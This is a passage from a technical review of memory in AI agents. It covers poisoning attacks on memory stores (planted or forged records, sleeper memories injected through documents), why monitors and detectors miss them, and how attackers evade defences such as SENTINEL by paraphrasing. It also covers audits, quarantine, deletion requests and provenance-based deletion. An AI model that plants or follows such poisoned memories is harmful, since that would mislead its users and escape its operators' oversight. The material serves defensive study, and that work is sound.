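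Those planted texts each promoted one wrong answer, which makes them easier to recognise than a case like 212. *Who Taught the Lie?* reports that the method fails when an attacker disguises the connection between text and answer, so an investigator should also check where the records came from. Deshmukh and Das observe in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, while existing defences check only content. In the shop, the investigator could list everything that entered the memory store from the same account or within the same hour. Neither search reliably finds summaries. According to *MemLineage* (2026), a summary written from planted input looks like any other summary unless the system has recorded its provenance.

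### Planted entries that look ordinary

Studies of attacks show that a few entries can mislead an agent. AgentPoison assumes an attacker who can write to the store, and Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 80% of the time when planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store. MINJA requires no write access because the attacker only sends the agent requests, and the agent saves the harmful records itself. MemoryGraft plants false records of past successes, which the agent then imitates, much as Xiong and colleagues' agents followed their own flawed cases.

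In sleeper memory poisoning, the attacker tampers with a document or web page that a user later asks an assistant to read. The assistant then stores a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand, and this memory can affect conversations long afterwards. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step of the attack. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to change how it converses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Of the memories meant to change what an agent does with its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. When a separate program chose which stored memories to retrieve, the full attack, from planting a memory to its use, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related later conversations, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks.

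These attacks are hard for a monitor to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting the entry looks like a normal write, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Spot checks of the agent's behaviour are also likely to miss the entry. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, related requests retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time, but unrelated requests retrieved it at most 18% of the time.

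Reading the entries one by one doesn't help much either. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors built on language models missed 66% of planted memories. It gives the example of a rule to deal with urgent-looking emails first, which seems sensible but is harmful when one of those emails is a phishing attempt. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that did 91% to 97% of ordinary tasks correctly, and planted memories shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. A filter for unusual entries still left 43% of responses corrupted, and a method that sanitises memories left 27%.

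### How well audits find planted entries

Tan and colleagues combine removal tests with a check for contradictions between memories. They build a graph of the whole store, using a language model to mark pairs of similar memories that contradict each other. A memory that conflicts with many of its neighbours gets a high anomaly score. They then rank memories by a weighted average of the two scores, with 60% of the weight on the removal tests, and delete the top of the list. They tested this on MINJA attacks against a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before the audit, and after audits that used either signal alone or both.

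| Agent | Model | Before | Removal tests only | Contradictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions | DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

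When removal tests were used alone, 28% to 48% of the attacks still worked, which is what you'd expect if several planted records supported each other. Deleting the same number of memories at random barely helped.

The perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. When Tan and colleagues put 80% of the weight on the removal tests instead of 60%, the attack's success rate rose to between 19% and 40%. The audit also became less effective as the number of planted records grew. For the question-answering agent, they report that no attacks succeeded when 20% of the store was planted, but 40% to 70% did when 25% was. (This doesn't quite match their main results, which give 10% for DeepSeek at the 20% level.) The shopping agent's audit worked at 15% and failed at 24%. With that many planted records, removing one changes little, and contradictions are harder to notice because the planted records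 agree with each other. An attacker who concentrates on one topic could probably dominate that topic's search results with a much smaller share of the store.

The harm score also made the task easier than a real investigation. For the questions, it counted an answer as harmful only if the question contained the attacker's trigger word and the answer was one of the attacker's labels. An investigator who didn't know the trigger or the labels would have to define harm from complaints. Tan and colleagues report attack success but not how many harmless memories the audit deleted, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

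Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard has the model reason from each retrieved memory separately and discards memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson in what to avoid. Wei and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. On the health-records agent EHRAgent, it cut the rate at which AgentPoison's records got through retrieval from 100% to about 2%, but the attack still achieved its final goal in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and the search method. It cut MINJA's success rate from about 67% to 26% on one model and from 66% to 23% on the other. In one configuration, accuracy on ordinary health-record tasks fell from 83% to 71%, although other defences lowered it further.

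The consensus check works only when most of the retrieved memories are sound. When Wei and colleagues had the Llama agent retrieve eight memories instead of four, the attack's final success rate fell from 36% to 4%. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted the method for its own tests, had to skip the check when only one memory was retrieved, because there was nothing to compare it with. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds that the method doesn't suit stores of plain facts, which provide no lines of reasoning to compare.

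An attacker can also plant enough false records to form a majority. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, planted forged records of the agent's reasoning, which falsely described a safety check as already done. Further forgeries cited the earlier ones as precedent. On a health-records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and A-MemGuard did not stop it in any trial. On a question-answering agent, A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 52% to 46%.

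Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, looks for signs of forgery, such as a record that refers to more past runs than the store contains. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on the health-records and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent. It raised no false alarms on 326 genuine records, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten genuine records in a store of 1,000. But the researchers derived some of the signs from the attack's own templates. When an attacker who knew SENTINEL's patterns paraphrased the forgeries, its main check gave no significant protection.

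### Deleting quickly or keeping the evidence

Deleting case 212 immediately may prevent more improper refunds, but it also destroys evidence that the investigator needs. The text helps to find near-duplicates, the account and time of writing may identify an attacker, and nobody can repeat the removal test without the record. Tan and colleagues score every suspect entry before deleting any, because each early deletion would change the results of later tests.

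Quarantining a suspect record stops the harm as fast as deleting it, and preserves the evidence. The operator can also restore the record if the suspicion proves wrong, which matters because most of these tracing methods produce some false alarms. The quarantine must keep any software that writes summaries in the background from reading the record, or that software will keep deriving new memories from it.

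Some entries need a human decision in any case. *memorywire* (2026) tested clean-up on a store with 30 planted entries of five kinds. One kind hid a harmful instruction inside an otherwise true record from a trusted source. No automatic method removed any of these except by wiping the store, because deleting the instruction also deletes the fact. The tool therefore quarantines them for a person to review. Detectors that looked only for suspicious content scored 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, where doing nothing and erasing everything both score 0.

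A gentler approach makes suspect records harder to retrieve without barring them. DREAM, the method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each record's similarity score by a weight between 0 and 1. It adds random noise to every embedding and gradually lowers the weights of records that react abnormally. A record that later proves useful can regain its weight. DREAM reduced AgentPoison's success on the health-records agent by more than 95%. Judging by the printed formulas, however, the abnormality score depends, apart from the noise, only on an embedding's length and its angle to the store's average embedding, so a harmful record with an ordinary embedding could go undetected. The agent can still retrieve a suspect record while its weight is falling, so full quarantine is safer for a record that has failed a removal test.

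Private records are an exception. If a customer wants a home address erased, keeping it for an investigation prolongs the harm the customer complained about. The shop could delete the text and keep only the record's identifier, its date and the list of tasks that retrieved it. Other quarantined records need an end date and someone responsible for meeting it, because they are still on disk and a change to the search settings could make them retrievable again.

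## Giving the order to delete

Once someone has decided which record to delete, the order still has to reach the store. A customer can ask the agent in conversation to forget an old address. A user of a commercial assistant can delete an item from a list in its settings. A developer can call the store's delete function with the record's number.

These routes differ mainly in who works out what the order covers. In conversation, the agent's software has to recognise a message as an order, identify the records it refers to and change the store. On a settings page, users can choose only from the items the company shows them, and the company decides what else is deleted with each item. A developer who supplies a record number has already chosen the record, so the store only has to delete it.

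### Asking the agent to forget

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested deletion requests made in conversation, using the benchmark BEMULA, released in October 2026. It consists of 50 long conversations between an invented user and a scripted assistant, most spread over many sessions. The users make 135 requests to forget something, and each time the assistant confirms that it has done so.

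Of these requests, 32 concern a single fact, such as a medical check-up, and 23 name a combination of facts. Another 26 cover a whole category, such as everything about the user's finances, and 20 cover a period of time. In 21 requests, the user replaces an old fact with a new one. The remaining 13 target a conclusion that the user never stated but an agent could work out from other facts, such as how long the user has lived in their home.

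A system that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it perfectly. Each conversation therefore has a paired control, in which small talk takes the place of the request and the confirmation. Xie and colleagues put the same question to the system after each version. To earn credit for forgetting, it must answer correctly in the control and report that the information is unavailable after the request. (For a replacement, it only has to give the new fact.)

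The benchmark has 1,742 questions. Some test whether the system still knows facts that nobody asked it to delete, and whether it can learn a new fact of the same kind. Another 1,030 are attempts to extract the forgotten fact, for instance by asking about it indirectly, asking the system to confirm a guess, or telling it to ignore earlier deletion requests. A language model graded the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled items.

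Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a "full-context" model, which has no memory store and reads the whole conversation in its prompt. They ran each on up to three language models. A request passed only if the system answered every related question correctly. LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, passing two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Two other combinations of system and model passed one request each, and the remaining 16 passed none.

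This pass mark is strict. A request about one fact involves about 11 questions, so a system with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would pass only 31% of such requests. But the scores on the separate tests are also low. The table shows them as percentages for the two stronger language models, GPT-5.6-Luna first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second.

| System | Recalled the facts in the control | Forgot on request | Kept other facts | Resisted extraction |
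|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 84.4 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 / 72.8 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
| LangMem | 50.4 / 92.0 | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 / 87.9 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 / 73.2 | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| LightMem | 92.9 / 94.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
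| SimpleMem | 93.3 / 90.6 | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 |

The scoring rule makes some of these figures look worse than they are. The system gets no credit for resisting an extraction attempt that also fails in the control, so LangMem's score of 35.7% does not mean that the other 64.3% of attempts succeeded, although Xie and colleagues describe it roughly that way. LangMem on GPT-5.6-Luna recalled only half of the facts in the control, so its score of 20.0% for keeping other facts probably reflects poor storage as well as excessive deletion.

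### Why the requests fail

In most of these systems, the request never leads to a deletion. Naive RAG, the simplest design, saves every message and cannot remove any, so it stores the request as another message. LightMem revises its memories only offline, too late for a request made during the conversation. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them, so a request can affect only the notes from its own stretch. A-MEM cannot delete notes either, but it can rewrite an old one when a related message arrives. With GPT-5.6-Luna, A-MEM forgot 46.2% of the single facts it was asked to forget, more than any other memory system.

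Mem0 has a delete operation. It compares each new message with similar memories to determine whether to add, update or delete something. On GPT-5.6-Luna, it forgot none of the single facts, and its failed answers usually repeated word for word the information that should have been deleted, so it evidently rarely used the delete operation.

Replacement requests seemed to work much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new fact at least 61.9% of the time. But the old fact often remained in the store, and no system scored above 30.5% for resisting attempts to extract it. For example, an agent that uses a customer's new address may still have the old one stored.

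Of the systems Xie and colleagues tested, only LangMem has a removal function designed to work during the conversation, and they had to switch it on. LangMem can remove only the notes it retrieves while processing the latest messages. As the store grows, the search is more likely to miss the right note, which may be why LangMem's forgetting score on GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 66.7% in the shortest fifth of the conversations to 21.9% in the longest. LangMem also deleted facts nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address.

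The full-context model has no store to edit, so it can only follow the instruction to stop using a fact. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it tended to apply this instruction too broadly. It failed 81 of the 150 questions about facts it should have kept, 66 of them by replying that it didn't have the information. All the facts were still in its prompt, and a later instruction could undo the earlier one. On GPT-5.6-Luna, it scored only 9.7% on resisting prompts that told it to disregard deletion requests.

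Ohrimenko (2026) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that older and smaller models almost entirely ignored requests to delete facts, even though their instructions told them to remove anything the user asked them to. In a test with facts about 100 invented people, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano answered every question about the target facts correctly before the request. Afterwards, GPT-4.1-nano still answered 96% correctly and GPT-5-nano 98.5%. On another dataset, GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the "deleted" facts rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests repeated the facts and brought them closer to the questions.

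BEMULA tests whether a memory system can interpret a request, not whether its delete function works. Xie and colleagues never called a delete function on the user's behalf, because they wanted each system to act on ordinary language. Mem0's low scores therefore don't show that its delete function would fail if a program called it. BEMULA's conversations are also synthetic and contain personal facts, so the results may not carry over exactly to an agent that stores cases about refunds.

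### Matching a command to the right record

Once the software has recognised an order to delete, it must find the record that the order describes. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Yang (2026) tested this step in June 2026 on 13 configurations of memory systems. The test program gives an explicit command, such as to purge everything about a certain email address, and then searches the store. It checks whether the top ten results contain the text that should remain and none of the text that should be gone. The main test has 385 deliberately difficult cases.

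Some configurations use no language model, some use one when they save a memory, and others use one when they carry out a deletion. MemPalace, which keeps everything by design, failed all 385 cases.

Without a language model, three stores that can delete passed between 62.9% and 68.3% of the cases, but they failed on different ones. Yang's own system, LETHE, finds records to purge by matching words. It passed 82% of the cases in which two identifiers began alike, such as the email addresses of two people named Alice, but only 5% of those in which the same identifier appeared with different capitals or spacing, and none in which it appeared in another script. Mem0, which searches by embedding, passed only 31% of the cases with similar identifiers, but 47% of those with different capitals or spacing and 55% of those with another script.

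A-MEM, which uses a language model to tag each memory when saving it, passed every case with a variant spelling or script and failed every case with similar identifiers. Yang credits the language model for the successes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Letta and OpenMemory had almost the same results without using one to save or find memories. Similarity search alone can evidently connect two spellings of a name and can also confuse two people whose names are nearly alike.

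Using a language model at this stage can also make the results worse. Mem0 passed 68.3% of all the cases without its language model and 43.6% with it. The model usually linked a new fact to the old one and kept both. Yang ran Mem0 on DeepSeek-V3, but Mem0's developers had tuned its instructions for an OpenAI model, so the drop may be smaller in normal use.

The best results came from using a model at the moment of deletion to match the command to stored records and return a short plan for the software to carry out. LETHE improved from 63.4% to 91.7%, and the store that comes with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, from 62.9% to 93.2%. The model was especially useful when a record contained two facts and only one was out of date. Both stores had failed all of these cases, but passed 78% and 85% of them with the model. It hardly helped with similar identifiers, where LETHE's score fell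 from 82% to 79%. Each case took about 2.3 seconds with the model and 74 milliseconds without it, and all 385 cases together cost about $0.17.

The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3, the model that planned the deletions, had also drafted 253 of the 385 test cases. On 77 cases written by outsiders, the improvements were 11.7 and 18.1 percentage points, compared with 28.3 and 30.3 on the main test. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, raised the main scores by only about 13 points, and the software couldn't read the plans that Llama-3.1-70B produced. The scoring is also sometimes wrong. If a store correctly deletes order 212 but keeps order 2120, the test can count a failure because "212" still appears within "2120". Yang attributed 30% of a sample of LETHE's failures to errors of this general kind.

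### Deleting too much

A program can reduce the risk of missing something by deleting every record that resembles the request, but it also deletes records the user wanted to keep. Ohrimenko measured this with facts about 20 of the invented people. The program deleted every message whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With a threshold of 0.2, the model could still answer 9% of the questions about the facts meant to be deleted and 86% of those about the facts meant to be kept. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 removed nearly all the remaining traces, but the model could answer only 25.8% of the questions about the facts meant to be kept.

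The right threshold also varied with the data. At 0.8, the model could still answer about 80% of the questions about deleted facts in this set, but only 40% in a set of conversations between people. An operator would have to test the threshold on records like those in the store, and retest it as they changed.

Some requests are ambiguous even to a careful human reader. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to forget that they live in Paris, but who has also mentioned running along the Seine. Deleting a long message that contains the address also deletes anything else in it that the user needs. In the shop, "forget the late refunds" could mean only case 212 or every refund after the deadline, including exceptions that a manager approved.

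### Memory controls in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

Settings pages avoid some of this guesswork because the user points to the item. In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried deleting information from three commercial assistants. After the user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to forget a fact, it used the fact in its next reply. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user deleted a fact from the list of saved memories and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the fact, but later referred to it because it was still in the chat history.

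The user of Gemini 3.6 Flash deleted the four-message part of the chat that mentioned Paris, but replies about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre remained. When the user asked for help with a job application, Gemini named Paris as the preferred city. These single demonstrations show that such failures happen, but not how often.

According to the companies' help pages, each assistant has several separate stores, which explains much of this behaviour. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Microsoft's pages on Copilot, and Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

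| Product | What the user does | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, but ChatGPT should mention the information less | The original source |
| ChatGPT | Deletes a saved memory | That memory | Chats that mention the information, and possibly a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Deletes a chat | The chat, at once from view and normally within 30 days from OpenAI's systems | Saved memories and separately saved files |
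| Copilot | Deletes a saved memory | That memory | Details that Copilot inferred from chats |
| Copilot | Deletes every chat that mentions a fact | The inferred details about it, within seven days | Saved memories |
| Copilot | Turns off the chat history setting | All inferred details, after 30 days | Saved memories |
| Gemini | Deletes a chat | The chat, anything created in it and the related activity record | Copies that human reviewers have examined |

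OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days for security or legal reasons, or if it has already unlinked the chat from the user's account. Google wrote in March 2025 that it keeps Gemini chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, separately from the user's account. By default, Google deletes other Gemini activity after 18 months.

Deleted information can also come back. If a ChatGPT user deletes the remembered information and turns memory off, the old chats remain, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Microsoft says that turning Copilot's chat history setting back on within 30 days restores the deleted memories. To remove something from ChatGPT completely, a user has to check the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, saved files and connected apps. Checking the summary alone isn't enough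 because it doesn't list everything ChatGPT may remember.

If a company that uses Copilot sets a policy to delete chats after three months, the policy doesn't apply to Copilot's memories. Administrators can search for and delete these memories with other tools, but Microsoft's audit log doesn't record memory actions, so an auditor couldn't use it to confirm that an employee had deleted a memory on a given date.

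### Deleting by record number

A developer who calls the delete function with a record number is responsible for choosing the right record. Deleting by number suits an operator who has already traced a failure to case 212, because the operator can read the case, delete it and then check that looking it up returns nothing. But cases 305 and 318 and the summary S will still be in the store, and the text of case 212 may remain on disk.

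Users seldom know record numbers, however, so a program has to find them, which brings back the earlier difficulties. A-MEM and OpenMemory delete by number, so software given a description has to search for the record first. If the search picks the wrong Alice, the store will delete her record as reliably as it would the right one. Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of linked facts, also deletes by number and cannot purge by description. Partly for this reason, Yang marked 143 of the 385 cases as not applicable to Graphiti.

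When a user asks for a deletion, the routes can work together. The agent finds the records that seem to match, the application shows them to the user, and a program deletes the ones the user approves. Ohrimenko recommends a confirmation step of this kind. It would also help prevent planted instructions from tricking an agent with access to the delete function into erasing useful records. Confirmation is likely to work less well for broad requests, such as deleting everything about the user's finances, because few people will read a list of 200 records before approving it.

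## Finding the derived memories that must go too

If the shop deletes case 212 by its record number, the agent can still retrieve the summary, the rule and the three later cases that came from it. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much derived material survives in six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. They deleted source records, corrected them or made them obsolete by changing a tool, then let each system update itself as usual. Depending on the system and the type of change, between 70% and 94% of the affected records stayed available to the agent, and at least 92% of its later actions still used the invalidated information.

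### The closure of a record

To find this material, a program needs provenance, the recorded links from each derived memory to the records it came from. The links form a provenance graph, in which an arrow runs from each record to every record that the agent wrote from it. Ameur and colleagues write P(*o*) for the parents of an object *o*, meaning the records directly behind it, and Anc(*o*) for all its ancestors, meaning its parents, their parents and so on. A source, such as a user's message or a tool's output, has no parents. If Φ is the set of objects to delete, its closure is

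Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅},

which is Φ together with every object that has at least one ancestor in Φ. A program can compute it by starting at the deleted record and following the arrows forward until it finds nothing new. For case 212, the search goes as follows.

| Steps from case 212 | Record | How the agent wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary S | From 20 cases, including case 212 |
| 1 | Cases 305 and 318 | With case 212 in the prompt |
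| 2 | Rule R | From S |
| 3 | Case 340 | With R and the official refund policy in the prompt |

The closure therefore consists of case 212, S, R and cases 305, 318 and 340. It excludes the other 19 cases that S was derived from, because the arrows run from them to S. It includes case 340 even though the agent never read case 212 while handling that request and may have reached the right decision by following the official policy. The closure contains everything that case 212 could have influenced, whether or not it did any harm.

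A search for similar text would return a different list. A case in which the agent correctly refused a late refund may closely resemble case 212 without being derived from it, while R, which was derived from case 212, may share hardly any words with it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, included this distinction in a benchmark in which one memory resembles an outdated record but does not depend on it. They trace dependency tracking to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, AI programs that stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when those reasons no longer held. Databases do something similar when they refresh a stored result after the underlying rows change.

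The benchmark offers only modest evidence that following the arrows improves answers. When Wang and colleagues switched this step off, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 on 300 questions, which could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplied the links, whereas a working system has to record them as it writes each memory. If the shop's system recorded no links, the only list certain to include the whole closure would be everything the agent wrote after case 212.

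### DeLLM and narrower prompts

Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a program that sits between a user and a language model and keeps a provenance graph of their conversation. In its terms, context(*m*′) is the set of messages in the prompt when the model wrote the reply *m*′. The dependence set of a message *m* is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ with m in context(m′).

The definition is recursive. It covers the replies that the model wrote with *m* in the prompt, the replies it wrote with any of those in the prompt, and so on, ending at replies that never entered another prompt. This set is the closure of *m*, with messages as the objects.

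Many chat programs show the model only a sliding window of recent messages, so one might expect older information to disappear without any deletion. Ohrimenko gives a counterexample with a window of five messages. In message 1, the user mentions living in Paris. The model reads this when it writes reply 4, which reflects the user's location. By the time the model writes reply 8, the window covers only messages 3 to 7, but reply 4 is among them, and reply 8 reflects the location too. Information can travel like this for as long as the conversation lasts. (By the definition, reply 6 also depends on message 1, which was still in its window, although Ohrimenko's worked example leaves it out.)

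A sliding window is a poor design for deletion. If every prompt includes the previous exchange, each reply depends on the one before it, so deleting an early message means deleting every later reply. A running summary in every prompt has the same effect.

DeLLM keeps the dependence sets small by limiting what the model reads. It opens a fresh session for each new message and adds at most five stored messages, each with a similarity to the new one above 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. It then stores the reply and draws arrows to it from everything in the prompt. When the user asks for a deletion, DeLLM finds the matching messages and removes them, along with every message it reaches by following the arrows. It doesn't store the deletion request, since storing it would put the fact back into the conversation.

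Ohrimenko tested this with facts about invented people and invented authors. The table shows how often the model correctly answered questions about the deleted facts, alongside the score of a model with no memory.

| Facts | Model | Before deletion | After deletion | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1% |
| People | GPT-5-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Authors | GPT-4.1-nano | 95% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
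| Authors | GPT-5-nano | 92.5% | 37.5% | 35% |

After the deletion, both models did about as well as guessing would. Ohrimenko checked the store by hand and found none of the answers in it. Answers about the other facts did not get worse. Those about the authors improved from 83.5% to 89.3% with GPT-4.1-nano and from 76.3% to 85.3% with GPT-5-nano, perhaps because the deleted facts no longer took up space in the prompt. Deletion by similarity, described earlier, removed the traces this thoroughly only by also deleting most of the facts the user wanted to keep.

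Narrow prompts can reduce accuracy somewhat even when nobody deletes anything. On questions about long conversations between people, DeLLM answered 79% correctly with GPT-4.1-nano and 69% with GPT-5-nano, while the same models scored 84% and 76% with the whole conversation in the prompt. On questions about a longer history, DeLLM beat the full-history prompt by 21 points on one model and 2 on the other.

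The deletion tests were fairly easy in one respect. The user mostly stated separate facts and the model acknowledged them, so long chains of dependent replies were unlikely. An agent that keeps learning from its own past cases would have larger dependence sets. The graph also has no arrows between the user's own messages, so deleting the message about Paris would leave a separate remark about running along the Seine in memory.

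Ohrimenko calls the definition stringent and suggests looser versions for some applications. One would delete only the replies that had *m* directly in their prompt. Another would keep a reply if *m* was in its prompt but did not significantly influence the reply.

### Which records count as parents

Ameur and colleagues compared a strict and a loose way of recording a memory's parents. The *sound rule* counts everything in the writer's prompt as a parent: the new messages, any earlier messages the software includes and every memory it retrieves. The software can record all this without knowing how the model works. The *attributed rule* counts only the most likely sources, which in their experiments were the three items in the prompt whose embeddings were closest to the new memory's.

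The attributed rule deletes far less, but one wrong guess about a memory's sources can leave a whole branch of the graph undeleted. The agent wrote S from 20 cases, and the attributed rule would record three of them. If case 212 is not among the three, deleting it leaves S in place, along with R and case 340.

Ameur and colleagues deleted the messages containing the planted secrets described at the start, then counted how many secrets an attacker with access to all the files could still learn something about. They ran the test with a small model on five long conversations and with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ten.

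| What the operator deletes | Secrets exposed, small model (of 35) | Secrets exposed, larger model (of 71) | Derived memories deleted, small model (of 967) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message only | 22 | 67 | 0 |
| Closure under the attributed rule | 3 | 13 | 21 |
| Closure under the sound rule | 0 | 0 | 491 |

The counts exclude data left in database files and backups, which the researchers made unreadable with an encryption scheme built on the same graph. In all 16 of the attributed rule's failures, the surviving memory revealed the topic, for instance that the user had a new door code, but not the code itself.

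*MemLineage* describes two ways to estimate influence better than by counting every item in the prompt as an influence. A second language model can score how much each item influenced the new memory, or software can read the attention weights of the model that wrote the memory, which determine how much that model draws on each part of its prompt. Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model often don't have.

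In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such an attention reader on labelled examples and set its threshold to miss about 1% of the true links. They tested it on the model calls in open-source programs from 2,103 families of code repositories. Depending on the model, it removed 44% to 66% of the false links that the sound rule would record. It also worked on repeated content, which makes removal tests fail, as happened in cases 212, 305 and 318. But the 1% is an average and holds only if the new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

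Losing even 1% of the links between records may be too much. Zhao and colleagues randomly removed links from a complete graph, then used the damaged graph to find and withdraw the closure of each deleted record. With 0.5% of the links missing, 8.6% of the affected records stayed in service. This rose to 17.7% with 1% missing and 61.8% with 5% missing, since a single missing link can hide everything beyond it. Saleh and colleagues report that deleting the closure left their test model unable to recover any secret, but they note that their provenance was complete by design. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* lists the reliability of this step in real memory systems as an open question.

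Researchers who track untrusted data through programs face the same choice. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes marking a model's output with the labels of all its inputs as "sound but may be overly conservative". *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps much of the benefit of both rules. It works out which inputs influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those inputs alone. In a memory system, the final text would then come from a short prompt whose contents the store could record in full. The excluded inputs could still have some influence, because the method chooses which inputs to keep by examining a response the model wrote with all of them in view.

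### What the sound rule guarantees

Ameur and colleagues prove that the contents of all the records outside the sound closure Cl({*s*}) are independent of the deleted source *s*. They treat the writer as a function W(ctx, θ, ω) of the text in its prompt, its weights θ and its random choices ω, and they assume that the sources are statistically independent of one another.

The proof is by induction on the order in which records entered the store. Every source other than *s* is independent of *s* by assumption. A derived memory *d* outside the closure has no parents inside it, because otherwise *d* would be inside too. Under the sound rule, the parents are everything the writer read, and the earlier steps have shown that they are independent of *s*. The weights and the random choices don't depend on *s* either, so *d* is also independent of *s*. The argument fails under the attributed rule,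 because the writer may have read something that the rule did not record.

The assumption that sources are independent may not hold for a working agent. If a customer sent a thank-you message for the improper refund in case 305, it would enter the memory store as a new source without parents, even though it also depends on case 212. To cover such messages, the shop would have to draw an arrow from the agent's action to the customer's reply, which would make the closure even larger.

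Ameur and colleagues point out three limits that no memory store can overcome. The model's weights may already contain the information from training. Other sources may repeat it, so deleting one message about a door code achieves little if the user mentioned the code twice. Someone may also have copied the information out of the system before the deletion request, for example by exporting a report.

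The limit on repeated information also applies when no other message states the fact outright. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into conversations that averaged 2,893 messages. For each secret, they also wrote ordinary messages that reveal it only in combination. A contract might name a firm, a filing name the firm's owner and a dinner booking name the owner's spouse. If D is the set of messages that state the secret, a deletion X succeeds only if

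D ⊆ X, and X ∩ E ≠ ∅ for every evidence set E,

where an evidence set is a smallest group of messages that together imply the secret. A secret had about 16 such sets on average. They overlapped so much that deleting three well-chosen messages was usually enough to break them all, and five always were.

Zhang and colleagues first deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything derived from them. In the simplest of their five memory designs, the assistant's correct answers about the secrets fell from over 90% to between 57% and 60%. This drop overstated how effective the deletion was. When the researchers gave the same models the surviving evidence directly, the models worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets across the five designs. In a further test, the system's search returned 20 messages and a language model chose ten of them to delete as well, but 39% to 76% of the secrets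 were still recoverable. The search often missed the right messages because they looked nothing like the request.

These figures show how serious the problem can be but not how common it is, because the researchers made sure that every secret had a trail of evidence. A provenance graph would not help here, because the evidence consists of separate sources with no links between them.

### How far one deletion spreads

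The sound rule has to delete many derived memories to keep its guarantee. In the small model's run, deleting a single message removed 58 of them on average and 234 in the worst case, compared with an average of 2.5 under the attributed rule.

A short calculation explains the size of the losses. Suppose that users delete a random share *p* of all the source messages, and that *f* source messages lie behind a given memory, directly or through other memories. The memory survives only if all *f* of them do. Each one survives with probability 1 − *p*, so the memory survives with probability about

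(1 − p)^f.

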